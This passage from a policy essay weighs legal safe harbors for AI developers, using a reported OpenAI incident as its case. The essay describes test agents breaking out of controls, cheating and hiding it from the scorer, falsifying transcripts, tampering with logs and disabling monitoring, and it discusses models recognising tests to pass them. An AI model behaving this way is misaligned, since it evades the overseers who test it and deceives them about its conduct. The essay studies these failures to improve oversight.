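- **Comparison with other developers.** An OpenAI spokesperson said that every major lab had identified the same challenge. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days. A judge could take this as a sign that OpenAI's practice was normal, or that the whole industry had fallen behind, as Judge Hand thought possible in *The T.J. Hooper*.
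- **Investigating and dealing with the danger.** OpenAI did this poorly in May and June. After July 20 it did much better, shutting down the prototype, admitting outside reviewers and publishing a detailed report.

The decision to resume on July 7 would be the hardest for OpenAI to defend. Waiting a few more weeks would have delayed a measurement, whereas the agents had already shown they could defeat the controls. The court could give that decision full weight under SB 1047's list, but might never consider it under a safe harbor for companies that followed their protocols.

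### When a model can recognize a test

Most safety protocols rely on tests, and a test result is good evidence only if the model behaves in the test as it would in ordinary use. Suppose Larkfield's model would attempt a break-in during 2 percent of real tasks, and the standard allows 1 percent. If the model recognizes 80 percent of test tasks as tests and behaves well on those, testers will see attempts in only 0.4 percent of runs, and Larkfield will pass. If it recognizes 99 percent of test tasks, there is about an 82 percent chance that 1,000 test runs will show no attempts.

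Larkfield would have done nothing dishonest, and an auditor who repeated the tests would get similar results. A safe harbor that required passing scores would protect Larkfield from penalties for a model twice as dangerous as the standard allowed.

Models can already recognize many tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. This doesn't establish that models behave differently when they recognize a test, but it removes one reason to assume they don't, which is that they can't tell tests from real use.

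The July incident is stronger evidence that test records can mislead. The agents were taking a hacking test in which some tasks were impossible by mistake. Many agents worked out how to cheat and worked hard to hide it from the automated scorer. METR found that agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. OpenAI also reported attempts to erase or tamper with logs. A developer claiming a compliance defense would normally offer such logs as proof.

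Test results also depend on the setup. After the incident, OpenAI built a new test and found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure could drop more than 100-fold when they ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software. OpenAI can fairly cite this as a sign that its products are safer than its experiments. But a company could pass or fail the same standard depending on which setup it tested, so the standard would have to specify one.

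Testers have some ways around these problems. The agents' written reasoning openly described their deception, and OpenAI found that an automatic reviewer it uses in its products would have flagged many of their dangerous actions. But according to the Associated Press, Bonta's complaint cites a later OpenAI report that agents inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. Reading a model's reasoning works only as long as the model writes it down honestly and the monitor keeps running.

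Failing a safety test is better evidence that a model is dangerous than passing is that it is safe. A model that breaks into a system during a test can do so and sometimes will. If it doesn't, it may be safe, or it may have recognized the test, or the testers may have given it the wrong task. A legislature could therefore treat a failure as strong evidence against the developer and a pass as only one sign of care.

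### Who would check, and who would pay them

Outside verifiers could examine a developer's training data, internal messages and incident records as well as its test scores. The value of a certificate depends on how much of this they see. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists both Ball and Weil among its many contributors, without implying that they endorse all of it. The paper sorts audits into four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, auditors rely heavily on information from the company, and no audit today goes beyond this level. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company. The paper recommends the second level as a near-term goal for the leading developers and considers the top two not yet feasible.

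Nobody can perform an audit that rules out deception. This is a serious problem for a full safe harbor, where a judge may not question the certificate. If the judge may weigh the certificate with other evidence, a weaker audit can still be useful, provided the auditor states how much it covered.

Nobody has a reliable count of qualified verifiers. Many firms can certify a management system under ISO/IEC 42001, but that doesn't qualify them to judge whether a frontier model is dangerous. Khan concludes that a pool of people qualified to audit frontier AI "does not meaningfully exist today". The EU code already allows for a shortage, since signatories must normally bring in outside evaluators but can go without them if they search properly and find nobody suitable.

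The outside review of the Hugging Face attack gives an idea of the work involved. METR sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, to OpenAI for six days. They had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files to examine. At ten seconds each, one person would need about 24 working days to read the messages and files alone. The reviewers delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as "often-unreliable".

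METR took no payment from OpenAI, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models for its experiments, worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI set the scope and could redact confidential information. METR reported making no other redactions important to the conclusions, except where the report noted them. OpenAI also shared more data when the reviewers asked, and twice invited them back. But METR acknowledged that it depends on good relationships with companies, and that not wanting to discourage them from inviting outside investigators affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. Unpaid reviewers avoid one source of pressure, but they still need the company's permission to return.

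Under most proposals the developer would also pay its auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did before the experiment there. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods before staff move between auditors and developers. It also proposes a body to audit the auditors, modeled on the one that oversees accountants in the United States.

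The government could do the checking itself. Khan notes that private assessors make sense when there are too many assessments for officials to handle, but only about five companies build frontier models. She argues that a government team could start sooner and would not depend on a developer for its fees. It would have trouble hiring, because most people with the right skills work for those five companies and earn more there. It would probably hire some of those companies' employees, so it would need rules to keep them from assessing their former employers.

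METR has since urged companies to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with access to the models and training data. It has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers broke out of tests, faked results or acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. A verifier with that access could compare a developer's claims with what its models did, which is a better check than rereading its test reports.

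### Improving the standards and letting the defense lapse

Supporters of compliance defenses can concede most of this and reply that standards improve with use. A developer that expects legal protection has a reason to help write a standard and to complain when part of it is useless. Auditors learn which requirements companies can fake. Kierans and colleagues offer aviation as a precedent. Companies that write flight software must document and trace their work throughout the software's life, and regulators can audit it. In their view, this helped innovation by reducing uncertainty about liability.

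Aviation regulators had accidents to learn from and could ground a plane that failed. AI standards have also begun to respond to near misses. OpenAI, which had opposed California's earlier efforts, now wants the state to toughen SB 53, The Next Web reports. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) describes recommendations that California published on November 18 for legislation that would include safety and security standards and continuing oversight of developers. These proposals followed a breach, several investigations and a lawsuit, when no compliance defense protected OpenAI. They support the claim that standards improve with experience, but not the claim that developers need such a defense before they will help improve them.

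A safe harbor could also make the underlying standard slower to improve. Once companies are protected under the current text, they have a financial reason to resist a stricter version, and they know more about the technology than the officials who would revise it. If the protection had an expiry date, those companies would lose by delaying a revision. But the agency would need enough staff to review the standard on time, or a careful developer could lose its protection because of a backlog.

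Fixed dates would not be enough, since a model can change within weeks. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that an audit's conclusions should expire automatically when the assumptions behind them stop being true. A legislature could apply the same rule to the defense. If agents escaped from a standard type of test environment at one company, every developer using that type could lose its protection against claims over such escapes until it fixed the problem. This would give companies a strong reason to share news of near misses, but also a reason to hide their own, so the law would also have to require companies to report them.

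The remaining safeguard is the exception for known dangers. The Hugging Face breach suggests that this exception should treat what on-call staff know as the company's knowledge, and that it must specify how broadly to describe the danger. If the danger is defined as the particular flaw that responders found on July 5, OpenAI would keep its defense because it had dealt with that flaw. If it is defined as agents that were trying to escape and had the skill to succeed, OpenAI would lose the defense because it knew of that danger before it resumed the tests.
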